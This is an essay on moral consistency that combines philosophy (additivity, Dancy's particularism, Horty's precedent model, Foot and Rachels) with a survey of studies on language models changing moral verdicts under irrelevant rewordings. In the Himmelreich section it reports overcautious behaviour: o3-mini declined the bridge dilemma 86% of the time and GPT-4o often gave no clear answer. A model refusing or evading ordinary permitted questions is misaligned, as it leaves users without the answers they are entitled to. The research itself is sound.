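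The two factors might multiply, for example. Suppose every death of this kind starts with a wrongness of 10, and mitigating factors reduce it by m × d. Let m be 0 if the agent acts from greed and 1 if from mercy. Let d be 4 for killing and 9 for letting die.

| | Killing | Letting die |
|---|---|---|
| From greed (m = 0) | 10 − 0 × 4 = 10 | 10 − 0 × 9 = 10 |
| From mercy (m = 1) | 10 − 1 × 4 = 6 | 10 − 1 × 9 = 1 |

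Smith and Jones belong in the first row, where the method makes no difference, and the doctors belong in the second, where it makes a difference of 5. Someone who held this view could agree with everything Rachels says about the drownings and still think the doctrine about euthanasia roughly correct. The numbers are made up, so they are no evidence that killing is worse, but they do show that the drownings cannot settle the question for hospitals. Likewise, finding one pair of cases where killing seems worse does not show that it always is.

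Verdicts are also too coarse to show such differences reliably. Suppose a judge adds up a score for each factor and calls any total above 5 "wrong", and killing always adds 2. If letting die from greed scores 9 and letting die from mercy scores 4, killing scores 11 and 6. The verdict changes only in the merciful pair, although killing added 2 in both. A tester who sees only the verdicts cannot tell this judge from one who multiplies the factors. Rachels avoids part of this problem by asking which man behaved worse, not just whether each did wrong. But both men are so plainly wicked that a small difference between them would be easy to miss.

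Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, thinks that the fault lies in a crude version of additivity. One of Kant's views is that happiness makes things better when a virtuous person enjoys it and worse when a vicious person does. This would be contradictory if the value of a combination were always

v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(Y),

because happiness would then have to add the same amount to both lives. But the formula cannot be right. Put X in place of Y: "X and X" means no more than X, so v(X) = 2v(X), and everything has a value of zero. The mistake is to count overlapping content twice. Brown replaces the formula with

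v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(not-X or Y),

in which the last term covers only what Y adds to X. On this version, making a virtuous person happy and making a vicious person happy alter different parts of the whole, so one change can be good and the other bad. The corrected formula is compatible with Kant's view and with almost any other ranking of complete cases. It therefore rescues additivity without rescuing the contrast argument, which needed the crude version.

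### Reasons that change sides

In the table above, letting die is never worse than killing. The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy went further and argued that a fact can count for an act in one case, against it in another and not at all in a third. He calls this holism about reasons, and it applies to beliefs as well as actions. Normally, if something looks red to me, that is a reason to think it is red. But if I know I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, the same appearance is a reason to think it is blue. Dancy's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, gives similar moral examples. An act's illegality usually counts against it, but may count in its favour if the point is to protest against a law that meddles in private life. Wiping the brow of a torturer at work is considerate, but that is no reason to do it.

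A reason that is outweighed differs from one that never counted. If I break a promise to meet a friend because I have to take someone to hospital, the promise still counted, and I probably owe the friend an apology. If a robber made me promise at knifepoint, the promise may not have counted at all. Dancy calls the absence of threats an enabling condition, because it lets the promise be a reason without itself being a reason to do what I promised. A critic could try to restore a fixed rule by building such conditions into the reason, which would then be a promise made without threats, to do nothing immoral, and so on. Dancy replies that the list has no obvious end, and that the result is more like a guarantee that it contains a reason than a reason itself.

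Dancy draws a larger claim from this, known as particularism. Its boldest form is that there are no defensible moral principles. The more cautious form is that moral thought can be perfectly rational without them. Holism alone doesn't prove either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) points out that the conditions under which a fact counts for or against an act might themselves follow rules. Kant arguably held that someone's happiness counts in favour of an act whenever that happiness is compatible with the moral law and otherwise counts for nothing, which is both holistic and strictly principled. Dancy answers that if reasons are holistic, any true principles would be "cosmic accidents".

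Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith accepted that reasons might vary in this way but denied that morality could lack principles altogether. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) begins with how our verdicts change as we learn more. We judge it wrong that somebody broke a promise, then right when we learn that breaking it saved a life, then wrong again when we learn that many more people died as a result. Non-moral facts evidently guide the judgement at every stage. People learn to use "right" and "wrong" from a limited number of examples, and then apply the words to cases they have never met. If right acts had no pattern in non-moral terms, the examples would give people no basis for applying the words to new cases in one way rather than another, and nobody could learn the concept.

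Supervenience doesn't supply the pattern they need. It guarantees only generalizations such as that any act exactly like this one in every detail is also wrong. A complete list of these would be endless and full of irrelevant facts, so philosophers on both sides agree that it would not amount to moral principles. Nobody could learn a concept from it either. According to *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013), Jackson, Pettit and Smith also argue that any concept must apply to things because of how those things are, which would be puzzling if the things had nothing in common.

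Dancy compares moral knowledge to knowing the word "and", which is used differently in "two and two make four", "John and Mary lifted the boulder" and "And what do you think you are doing?" Competent speakers manage all of these uses without a core meaning. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects one neat principle, but related uses still form a pattern, and children learn it from examples. A different reply, which goes back to John McDowell, is that perhaps only someone who already has the moral concept can see the pattern. On this view, cruel acts would share their cruelty but no other feature that an observer indifferent to cruelty could pick out.

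The argument from learning seems sound, but it shows only that there is a pattern, which could be far too complicated for anyone to write down. So it gives a critic no principle for faulting a particular judge. Delphi's developers made a similar bet that a pattern exists, since training on judged examples can help with a new sentence only if the judgements follow some pattern, though not necessarily a moral one.

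### What a changed verdict proves

Suppose Ben and Carla have each promised to help a friend move house, and each now wants to visit a sick aunt instead. A judge excuses Ben but not Carla. The only difference anyone can find is that Carla made her promise in writing.

The two promises differ, so judging them differently doesn't violate supervenience. Universalizability at least lets a critic swap the names. If the judge still excuses Ben when he makes the written promise, the verdict depended on who made the promise. Otherwise, the judge has to treat writing as relevant for anyone in that position, including the judge.

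Given Kagan's objection, a critic cannot assume that putting a promise in writing adds the same weight to every promise, as it would if factors simply added up. If writing makes no difference to how seriously the judge takes a broken promise to return a book, that alone does not show that something is wrong. The critic must compare cases in which the other factors match too, or know how writing combines with them.

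If Dancy is right, putting a promise in writing might strengthen it in one case and make no difference in another, and a critic can demand at most an explanation for the different verdicts. Even that demand is controversial. Everyone agrees that two cases with different verdicts must differ in some relevant way. According to Dancy's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a believer in principles may require the judge to state a principle that separates the cases, while a particularist may require only some reason for treating them differently. Others would accept the different verdicts if a relevant difference exists, even when the judge doesn't know what it is.

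The last position is very lenient toward a careless judge, and Dancy admits a related worry about special pleading, since people who want to excuse themselves can always find some difference between their case and everybody else's. His remedy is to look again, as hard as one can, at the reasons in the case. This is sensible advice for an honest person, but it is much less useful to an outsider who has to decide whether to trust the judge, particularly if the judge can produce a justification for any side, as Lazar says current language models can.

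The argument from learning supports a different kind of check, which looks for a pattern across many verdicts. One pair of verdicts that seem inconsistent proves little, because the judge may be following a complicated pattern. But if a judge's verdicts over thousands of cases fit no pattern in the facts, however complicated, it is hard to see how the judge could be applying a moral concept. This check needs a large sample and cannot show which verdicts are mistaken.

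### Precedent as a test of consistency

Courts face this problem in practice. Judges in common-law countries must respect earlier decisions even though they share no complete theory of justice. They may depart from a precedent by pointing to a relevant difference, which lawyers call distinguishing the case. The philosopher John Horty turned this practice into an exact test, known as the reason model, by developing an idea of Grant Lamond's.

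In this model a decided case consists of a set X of factors, an outcome, and the reason U on which the judge relied. Each factor favours one side, and U contains only factors in X that favour the winner. Let Z be any set of factors on the winner's side and W any set on the loser's. The decision ranks W below Z, written W < Z, if

W ⊆ X and U ⊆ Z.

The idea is that the judge's reason was strong enough to defeat everything on the losing side, so it outranks any combination of the losing factors that were present. Any larger reason that contains it outranks them too. A collection of decisions is inconsistent if one decision implies W < Z, meaning that reason Z outranks reason W, and another implies Z < W. A new decision is acceptable if adding it to a consistent collection keeps the collection consistent.

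Suppose a judge has to weigh a promise (P) against a stranger's need (N). In the first case, the judge says the person must keep the promise, and gives the promise as the reason. This decision ranks P above N. The table compares it separately with each of three possible later decisions.

| Factors present | Verdict | Reason given | Ranking | Consistent with N < P? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, N | break the promise | N | P < N | no |
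| P, N, danger to life (D) | break the promise | N and D together | P < {N, D} | yes |
| P, N, D | break the promise | N | P < N | no |

If the judge decides that the stranger's need alone outweighs the promise, that reverses the earlier ranking. The judge can consistently decide that need and danger to life together outweigh the promise, because the first case involved no danger and so left that comparison open. The rankings are then N < P < {N, D}. In the last row, the judge cites need alone, which implies that the promise would have lost even without the danger and so contradicts the first case. A tester who recorded only verdicts would miss this inconsistency, because the facts and verdict are the same as in the row above.

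An extra reason also does not remove the inconsistency if it supports the losing side. If the second promise is in writing and the judge still lets need alone defeat it, the decision still conflicts with the first. A judge who wants more freedom in later cases can give a narrower reason in the first one. If the first promise had been in writing, and the judge had relied on both the promise and the writing, the decision would not have settled whether need outweighs an unwritten promise.

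None of this requires knowing whether promises really outweigh strangers' needs. A second judge who first decided that need outweighed the promise could be just as consistent. The model also leaves many questions open until a case comes up, which seems right, because few people have ranked every combination of reasons in advance. Later versions can handle a collection of decisions that already contains conflicts, as any real court's probably does.

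The test is exact because its user settles the hard questions in advance. A factor is either present or absent, so N covers both a stranger who needs directions and one who needs a kidney. Each factor always favours the same side, which Dancy would reject. Most seriously, the model places no limit on what can serve as D. If the judge had cited the stranger's red coat instead of the danger to life, the decision would be just as consistent with the first. To rule this out, someone has to use moral judgement to list the acceptable factors. The model also assumes that the stated reason was the real one, even if the judge made it up afterwards.

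### When the difference itself is in dispute

Almost nobody argues that the order of two answers on a page affects what a person ought to do. But people disagree about whether it matters that a victim is one's own child, a foreigner or an animal, and about whether doing harm is worse than allowing it.

Rachels's drownings are the standard case for one side of that last dispute, and Philippa Foot's 1967 paper on abortion, which also introduced the trolley problem, has a pair of cases that supports the other. In the first, a hospital has only enough of a drug to save either one patient who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each. Most people think the doctors should save the five and let the one die. In the second, the doctors could save five patients by killing a healthy person for body parts, and hardly anyone thinks they may do so. Saving the five means that one person dies in both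 cases. Foot explains the different judgements by arguing that the duty not to harm people is generally stricter than the duty to help them.

In *Killing and Starving to Death* (1979), Rachels argues that killing and letting die are morally equivalent, so our duty not to let people starve is as strong as our duty not to kill them. By that standard, almost everyone in a rich country is badly inconsistent, since they condemn murder but give little to famine relief. Those who defend a moral distinction between killing and letting die see no inconsistency. Rachels thought Richard Trammell had made the best case for the distinction.

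Neither pair of cases settles the dispute. Foot's two cases also differ in whether the doctors use the dead person's body to save the others, and Rachels's two share a motive that may outweigh everything else. Even a perfectly matched pair would be open to Kagan's objection.

A tester therefore sides with Rachels if they write pairs of questions that differ only in whether the agent acts or stands by, and count each changed verdict as a bias. Psychologists' usual name for the pattern, "omission bias", carries the same assumption. The tester would side with Foot if they marked a system down for giving both cases the same verdict. The rule that a flip rate of f implies an error rate of at least f/2 also depends on Rachels's view here. If a system changes its verdict in 30% of such pairs, Rachels should conclude that at least 15% of its verdicts are wrong, while Foot need not conclude that any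 are.

A tester can avoid taking sides on the ethics by comparing a system's verdicts with its own stated principles. If its stated principle is that killing is no worse than letting die, but its verdicts on matched cases condemn killing and excuse letting die, it is inconsistent by its own standard, whoever is right about the ethics. The tester would first have to check that the stated principle stays the same across several wordings of the question.

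## How often do models change a verdict when nothing morally relevant has changed?

Most published tests vary features that almost everyone considers irrelevant, such as the weather on the day of a quarrel or the letter printed beside an answer. How often verdicts change depends heavily on the feature. In one test with almost 130,000 judgements, trivial edits to a story changed 7.5% of verdicts, and retelling the whole story in another style changed 24.3%. In a smaller test with the same models, removing the instructions about how to answer changed 55% of verdicts.

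### Reddit quarrels told in new ways

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran both tests. They collected 2,939 posts from the first three months of 2025, choosing recent ones so that the models were less likely to have met them in training. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then wrote eleven altered versions of each post:

- Three versions had a surface edit, which removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one.
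- Two versions retold the whole story, one in the first person and one in the third.
- Six versions contained a persuasive cue, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

Four other models judged every version. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that differed from the model's usual verdict on the original post. The last three columns come from the smaller test, which changed the instructions but not the stories.

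| Model | Surface edits | Retelling | Persuasive cues | Noise floor | Explanation first | Instructions moved | No instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 12.1 | 3.9 | 21 | 39 | 47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1 | 22.8 | 10.7 | 6.2 | 13 | 11 | 53 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 10.6 | 13.4 | 27 | 19 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6 | 30.2 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 30 | 21 | 69 |
| All four | 7.5 | 24.3 | 10.8 | 8.3 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 55.0 |

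On average, two different models disagreed about the same unaltered post 29% of the time, so retelling a story changed a model's verdict nearly as often as switching to another company's model did.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the effect of surface edits as noise, because the share of verdicts that changed after these edits, 7.5%, is below the average noise floor of 8.3%. But GPT-4.1 and Claude, the two models with the most consistent verdicts across repeated runs, both had change rates above their own noise floors. The published floors also count every case in which three runs did not all agree. If a model wavers between two verdicts, the comparable floor is a third to two-thirds as high, or roughly 3% to 5.5% for the four models together. Surface edits therefore probably changed between 2 and 5 verdicts in every hundred.

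Some of those changes may have been justified. One sample edit removed a sentence giving the narrator's age, height and weight from a post about body image, where a reader could easily think they mattered. Still, most surface edits were as harmless as a remark about warm weather, and they rarely changed the models' verdicts. This is real progress from Delphi, which could reverse its judgement over a single word.

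### The girlfriend and the tea

The persuasive cues are harder to interpret. In one post, caffeine often gives the narrator's girlfriend severe anxiety. When she asks for a cup of Earl Grey, the narrator asks whether she is sure and gently tries to dissuade her, and she feels judged. The narrator ends the post by asking whether it was wrong to question her decision. Three of the four models answered that no one was at fault, and the fourth blamed the girlfriend.

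One altered version replaces the closing question with the narrator's statement "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three of the models now blamed the narrator. Claude called the narrator's behaviour "paternalistic", and DeepSeek wrote that the narrator had failed to respect the girlfriend's autonomy. Both criticisms apply equally to the original post, but neither model had blamed the narrator there.

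The narrator's confidence may be evidence about their character, but it's a weak reason for moving from "no one at fault" to "self at fault", because it came after the conversation about the tea. One could still defend the change, since the original question told the models which act to assess, and a person who upsets a partner and has no second thoughts may deserve less sympathy than one who worries about it.

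Across the whole set, narrators who defended themselves also received the verdict "self at fault" more often, by 1.9 percentage points on average. A sycophantic model would have done the opposite and agreed with the narrator. Reporting that other people disapproved raised blame by 4.3 points. Other cues were closer to evidence, such as "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", which describes a pattern of behaviour that a careful judge might well respond to. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that the 10.8% figure mixes reasonable responses to new information with susceptibility to rhetoric, and their design cannot separate the two.

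### The same quarrel under different instructions

In the main test, each model gave a verdict and then explained it. For the smaller test, van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the models 100 of the unaltered stories and asked for the explanation first, which changed 22.8% of the verdicts. They also moved the usual instructions, unchanged, from the user's message to the system message, a separate block of text where developers put standing instructions. That changed 22.5%. Neither change gave the models any more information about the quarrel.

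Finally, they removed the instructions and sent only the story. Most of the replies offered sympathy and practical advice. Another model sorted them into the five verdicts, with some errors, and 21% of the replies contained no verdict. The share of verdicts that put the narrator at fault fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. People who bring a quarrel to a chatbot usually just describe it, as in this condition, so a test that requires a verdict may be a poor guide to the advice they get.

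Across all the altered instructions, 2,110 verdicts switched between blaming and clearing the narrator, 1,715 of them in the narrator's favor.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that instructions matter more than anything else they varied, but the evidence doesn't establish this for the two milder changes. Their smaller sample contained equal numbers of four verdicts, as GPT-4.1 had given them. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts were "other at fault", which is by far the most stable. The smaller sample therefore had a larger share of fragile cases, which would have raised the flip rate under any change. The effect of removing the instructions is probably too large to explain this way.

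### Does a new narrator leave the evidence unchanged?

The 24.3% figure for retelling looks like the clearest failure of robustness in the main test, because the retold stories were meant to describe the same conflict. Two reviewers agreed that every altered post they checked preserved that conflict. For 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same under every surface edit but changed under a retelling.

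However, a judge may have good reason to treat the two kinds of account differently. A first-person account of a quarrel comes from one of the parties, who may have left out embarrassing details. A third-person account reads like a neutral observer's report, so its claim that the girlfriend overreacted normally deserves more trust. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva themselves warn that changing the point of view can alter how deliberate an act seems and how close the people are, either of which can matter morally.

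If this defence were right, a third-person retelling would mostly help the main character, whose version of events now looks like established fact. Instead, "self at fault" and "other at fault" verdicts both became rarer, while "all at fault" and "no one at fault" became more common. Distrust of interested witnesses would not obviously produce that pattern.

The details of the retellings suggest that most of the apparent effect of changing the narrator came from rewording. The original posts were already in the first person, so the first-person retelling kept the narrator and mainly removed the forum's slang, for example by replacing "AITA" ("am I the asshole") with "Am I at fault". It still changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version.

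The two questions also differ in meaning. Someone who forgets a friend's birthday is at fault but is hardly an asshole, so a model could answer the two questions differently and still be consistent. The instructions may have changed as well. The paper describes them in one place as tailored to each format and in another as identical across conditions. If the labels the model could choose from changed along with the story, some of the 24.3% is an effect of the instructions.

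The third-person retellings could also lose facts. The sample that van Nuenen and Sachdeva print is about a gaming chair the narrator got from an ex-boyfriend, and the retelling changes "my ex" to "their partner". Whether the couple has separated could easily affect who should keep the chair.

A cleaner test would keep the original question and labels and put "the main person says that" before each disputed claim, so the reader would know that the story still came from an interested party. Until somebody runs that test, the 24.3% is best read as an upper limit on the errors caused by changing the narrator.

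### Labels and the order of options

The letter printed beside an answer cannot be evidence about a moral question, so tests that change only the labels avoid this difficulty.

The best-known example began with the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail. Kazuhiro Takemoto turned its dilemmas into text and reported that language models shared several human preferences, such as saving people over pets. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated the work and found that the program generating the dilemmas had a flaw that distributed the characters unevenly between the two options. Choosing "Case 1" favoured the larger group about three-quarters of the time and favoured pets over humans just as often, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would have appeared to hold a set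 of moral preferences.

Oh and Demberg balanced the options and gave four open models the same dilemmas in 16 formats. Replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed between 20% and 53% of the answers. The most consistent model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same answer in all 16 formats on only 12.6% of the dilemmas, and the others did so on at most 1.3%.

The 12.6% sounds worse than it is. If each of the 15 new formats independently had a 13% chance of changing an answer, all 16 answers would agree only 0.87¹⁵ ≈ 12% of the time. Comparisons with the original format give a better idea of the problem. Llama 3.1 70B changed 16% of its answers on average when the labels stayed as "Case 1" and "Case 2", and 25% when they became letters. These figures include some noise, because the models sampled their answers at random.

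Many of the dilemmas also had no good answer. Oh and Demberg separately tested pairs of options that differed in one respect, and counted an answer as unstable unless it was the same in three formats. For Llama 3.1 70B, 16% of answers were unstable when the choice was between humans and pets, 22% when it was between more and fewer people, and 70% when only the characters' sex differed. Random picking would produce 75%. A fair judge has no reason to prefer killing men to killing women, but the prompt demanded a one-word choice, so flips of this kind may come from a proper lack of preference. When the choice was between killing pedestrians and sparing them with no one else at risk, accuracy was high across formats.

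Earlier, SaGE had shown that the rules of thumb a model gives can diverge when the question is paraphrased. Also in 2024, Zhou, Guo and colleagues, in *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models*, swapped the options in Scherrer and colleagues' scenarios for 12 models. They distinguished a preference for a position, such as whichever option comes first, from a preference for a particular letter. Llama 2 13B, for example, tended to choose "B" in ambiguous scenarios, whichever option had that label. The models' average consistency was 84.8% in clear cases but 60.7% in ambiguous ones, where picking at random would score 50%. Simply adding a few worked examples to the prompt corrected some of this, raising GPT-3.5's consistency from 53.9% to 78.9% on ambiguous scenarios and from 78.3% to 97.7% on clear ones.

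### Answering "no" to opposite questions

Many people ask for moral advice as a yes-or-no question. In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder published a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* comparing how models and people answer such questions. Dolan (2025) describes its four experiments in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. In the first, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and 285 Americans responded to 13 moral dilemmas and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good. The second tested reworded but logically equivalent dilemmas, with 474 new participants, and the third used everyday cases from Reddit.

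The models recommended inaction more often than people did, and they were also biased toward answering "no" however the question was worded. For example, a model might answer "no" both to "Should I report my colleague?" and to "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?"

The two biases reinforce each other in the first question, where "no" means doing nothing, and oppose each other in the second. Suppose a model favours inaction 90% of the time when inaction is the "no" answer, but 50% of the time when it is the "yes" answer. The average of 70% measures how far the model leans towards inaction, and the gap of 40 points measures how much its choice depends on which word stands for inaction.

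A model is plainly inconsistent if its choice of action depends on whether that action is labelled "yes" or "no", because no moral theory makes the right action depend on that label. A preference for inaction is less clearly inconsistent, since it could follow from Foot's view of doing and allowing harm.

People did much better on this measure. Their answers on the Reddit cases differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between the two ways of asking, according to 404 Media. Dolan reports that the models were far more sensitive to small differences in phrasing. This comparison is valuable because most studies of flips test no people, which makes it hard to know what rate to expect from a competent judge.

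The last experiment compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. The version trained as a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The version that had only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, did not, and neither did a version that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. Maier concludes that training the model to be a well-behaved chatbot caused the biases. People who rate answers one at a time could reward a cautious "no" without seeing that the model had also answered "no" to the opposite question. The experiment covers only one family of models, but it suggests that the biases come from a particular choice of training and that developers could avoid them.

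### Irrelevant stories before the question

Psychologists have reported that pleasant smells make people more helpful and that lawnmower noise makes them less helpful. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, looked for a similar effect in models. They took 30 short texts from a psychological database, ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant. One describes a quiet Saturday breakfast, and another a foul-smelling drunk who grabs the reader's sleeve outside a station. They placed a text before each moral question, with the word "Later" in between, and measured how much the probability of each answer changed. An answer can become less likely and still be the model's first choice, so this measure detects shifts that a count of changed verdicts would miss.

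GPT-4.1 barely changed its answers on Scherrer and colleagues' clear scenarios, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. Its probability of choosing the right action was 100.0% without a story and 98.6% after an unpleasant one. On the ambiguous scenarios, its probabilities moved by an average of 10.2% after neutral stories, 10.3% after pleasant ones and 11.4% after unpleasant ones. Since neutral stories had almost the same effect as emotional ones, the mood of the text can't have been the main cause, and any irrelevant paragraph seems to have been enough to move the probabilities.

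Unpleasant stories had a much greater effect on verdicts about brief everyday situations from Delphi's Norm Bank. GPT-4.1's average probability of answering "It's wrong" rose from 55.0% to 86.5%. For Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, it rose from 51.3% to 99.7%. Gemma was then judging practically everything to be wrong, so its verdicts carried practically no information about the situations.

It is unclear why GPT-4.1 is so steady on one set and so unsteady on the other. The Norm Bank items are very short, so the surrounding text can affect more of how they are interpreted. For this set, Shaw and colleagues also put the stories in the system message, which normally contains instructions that apply to the task.

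Telling the models to ignore irrelevant circumstances did not reliably help, and it made Gemma and a small Llama model worse. A reasoning trace from Qwen3 4B suggests one explanation. After a story about an untidy roommate, the model wrote that this experience "might influence their decision". It was predicting what a person in a bad mood would do, although it had been asked what it would do itself. Such a prediction could be accurate, so the wording of these questions matters. Shaw and colleagues removed stories extreme enough to excuse someone from a duty, such as a death in the family, but they admit they can't guarantee that the story is irrelevant in every pairing.

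Three of the four main models were small enough to run on modest hardware, and these showed the largest effects. The headline figure of shifts of "30% or more" doesn't describe GPT-4.1's behaviour on clear cases.

### Prompts that argue a side

The 78% contradiction rate that Nokhiz and colleagues reported in August 2026 comes only from the duty prompts in the dementia scenario. Across the whole study, 19 of 108 pairs of answers conflicted, or about 18%. The three models had between 7 and 20 billion parameters.

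The prompts also added arguments to the question. One described the child as violating a universal duty to tell the truth, while another described "rigid adherence to a rule" at the expense of a vulnerable person. Each ended with the question of whether "this" was morally correct. In a scenario about dismissing an employee, one prompt included praise for mercy and another included praise for steadfastness. A model that answers these prompts differently may be swayed by whichever argument it has just read, which would be a serious fault in an adviser, but it may also be responding to a consideration that the other prompt left out. The study is therefore better evidence that small models are open to persuasion than that they contradict themselves when nothing morally relevant has changed.

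### Are reasoning models steadier?

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so one might hope that their verdicts on a dilemma would depend less on its wording.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four reasoning models on the smaller sample with its altered instructions. The models' overall flip rate was 19.4%, ranging from 17.2% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 22.9% for QwQ-32B. The ordinary models had changed 22% to 28% of their verdicts between one set of full instructions and another, so reasoning brought little or no improvement. The reasoning models often re-examined their first answer. When they did so under all three sets of instructions, their verdicts agreed 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% for cases they never re-examined. Hard cases probably cause both the re-examination and the flips, so these figures don't show that re-examining an answer makes it worse.

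A March 2026 replication by Himmelreich, *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, found more mixed results. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl had reported that o1-mini, a reasoning model, approved of sacrificing one person to save several (the utilitarian answer) more often than GPT-4o did. Himmelreich repeated their questions 1,000 times per dilemma with each of four OpenAI models, then asked each question in four wordings, 100 times each. The original wording mentioned the trolley problem by name and asked "Should I pull the lever?" The others reversed the order of "Yes or No", described the scenario in full, or asked whether the act was morally permissible. The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers. The last two models in each group are reasoning models.

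| Dilemma and model | Original | "No or Yes" | Described | "Permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch: GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| Switch: GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Switch: o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Switch: o3 | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |
| Bridge: GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bridge: GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Bridge: o3-mini | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| Bridge: o3 | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 |

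The reasoning models were steady on the switch, where most people also agree, but on the bridge they varied more than GPT-4o did. Much of the variation came from refusals. On the original bridge question, o3-mini declined to answer 86% of the time, but it never declined when the prompt described the scenario. On the switch, 69% of GPT-4o's original replies gave no clear answer, so its rise from 14% to 99% was mostly a change from avoiding the question to answering it.

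Some of these differences are defensible. Someone who considers pushing optional can answer no to "Should I push?" and yes to "Is it permissible to push?", as GPT-4o-mini mostly did. On the switch, however, it always answered "Yes", even when the prompt swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no", which suggests that its consistency there had nothing to do with the dilemma.

Himmelreich also found an inconsistency by accident. On 5 March, GPT-4o answered "yes" to the original switch question 30% of the time. Nine days later, the same version did so 14% of the time. The rate was stable within each session. He suspects that OpenAI had changed the safety filters around the model but cannot rule out other causes. Researchers who measure the noise floor in a single afternoon will miss changes like this, and so will users who assume that last week's advice still stands.

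### Why ambiguous cases flip most

Flips cluster in cases where the verdict was in doubt to begin with. Zhou and colleagues found this when they swapped options, and Shaw and colleagues found it in GPT-4.1's responses to irrelevant stories. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, the posts on which a model disagreed with itself were about twice as likely to flip as those on which it was nearly unanimous. "Other at fault" was the most stable verdict, and "no one at fault" and "all at fault" were the least. (The exact rates are uncertain. The paper gives both 30.2% and 54.0% for "no one at fault", and its breakdown by verdict would imply an overall flip rate of at least 18%, although the overall figure it reports is 12.4%.)

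Arithmetic explains much of the difference in flip rates between close and clear cases. Suppose a change of wording multiplies the odds of "permissible" by two-thirds. The probability of that verdict falls from 50% to 40% for a model that was evenly divided, but only from 99% to 98.5% for one that was nearly certain. The wording had the same influence on both models, but only the first model's verdicts change noticeably. So even if a model rarely flips in clear cases, the wording may still influence it there and be outweighed by much stronger grounds for the verdict.

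The pattern makes the high rates less alarming in one way, since ambiguous cases are the most likely to have two acceptable verdicts. But people are also most likely to want advice about these cases. Small models can fail in clear cases too. In Shaw and colleagues' study, Llama 3.2 3B chose the right action in clear scenarios 96% of the time without a story, but only 75% of the time after a neutral story.

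Of the changes tested, small edits to the wording affected verdicts least. Retelling the story in a new style affected them more, as did changing the form in which the model had to answer. This may be because a small edit leaves the text recognisable as the same kind of document. Reddit posts, multiple-choice exam questions and private requests for advice come from different parts of the training data, in which people judge each other by different conventions. A model that has learned those conventions would blame people more readily when responding to a forum post than in a private conversation. This would explain why removing the instructions led models to clear so many narrators, though none of these studies tested the explanation directly.

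### How far the results apply to current models

Every model in these experiments dates from 2025 or earlier, and most are well behind those in use in December 2026. The figures apply to those systems when they were tested and can't be taken as the flip rates of today's chatbots.

It is hard to predict whether larger and newer models will be more consistent. Llama 3.1 70B was steadier than the smaller models in Oh and Demberg's tests, and GPT-4.1 was steadier than the small models in most of Shaw and colleagues' tests. But Zhou and colleagues found little connection between size and consistency, and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 did better than the 70-billion one. Newer models tend to be more decisive about any given scenario, which should reduce noise and the effect of small edits, but a decisive model can still be sensitive to format. GPT-4.1 repeated its verdicts more reliably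 than any other model in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's main test, yet it changed 39% of them when the same instructions moved from one message to another.

Repeating these experiments would take little work. Himmelreich needed only 100 answers per wording to detect the largest effects, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva have published their code. A new test should use recent posts, because a model may have seen the old ones, and should repeat every version of each question on several days. It should also include the condition where the user describes the problem without asking for a verdict.

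## Do models respond to the differences that do matter?

Robustness tests can't distinguish a system that understands a case from one that always gives the same answer. A judge also has to change the verdict in the right direction when the moral reasons change. Suppose somebody lied to a friend to protect a surprise party, and we then learn that the friend lost a job because of it. A judge should now think worse of the lie.

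Testing responsiveness is harder than testing robustness, which requires only a change that doesn't matter. To test responsiveness, a tester needs a change that does matter and some agreement about which way it should shift the verdict. Most researchers have therefore tested parts of the task, such as whether a model notices the relevant facts or whether its choices across many cases are consistent with one another.

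### Finding the relevant facts

One published dilemma concerns Emma, a tech reviewer who finds a new product "subpar and potentially harmful to users". She must either criticise it publicly or keep quiet to protect her relationship with the company. Almost every fact in the story matters, the wording identifies the harm, and the last sentence states the choice. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, argue that whoever wrote such a story has already done much of the work of identifying what matters morally. By contrast, someone who finds an injured person in the street has to pick out the injury from countless other details, such as the light and the day of the week.

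The team first gave 12 published dilemmas to six models and to members of the public. Both groups had to list the morally relevant features, rate their importance, explain why they mattered, reach a judgement and name any missing information. Then 590 non-expert online participants compared the answers in pairs. They preferred the answers of four of the six models to the human answers for picking out relevant features, and no model did worse than people on any of the five tasks.

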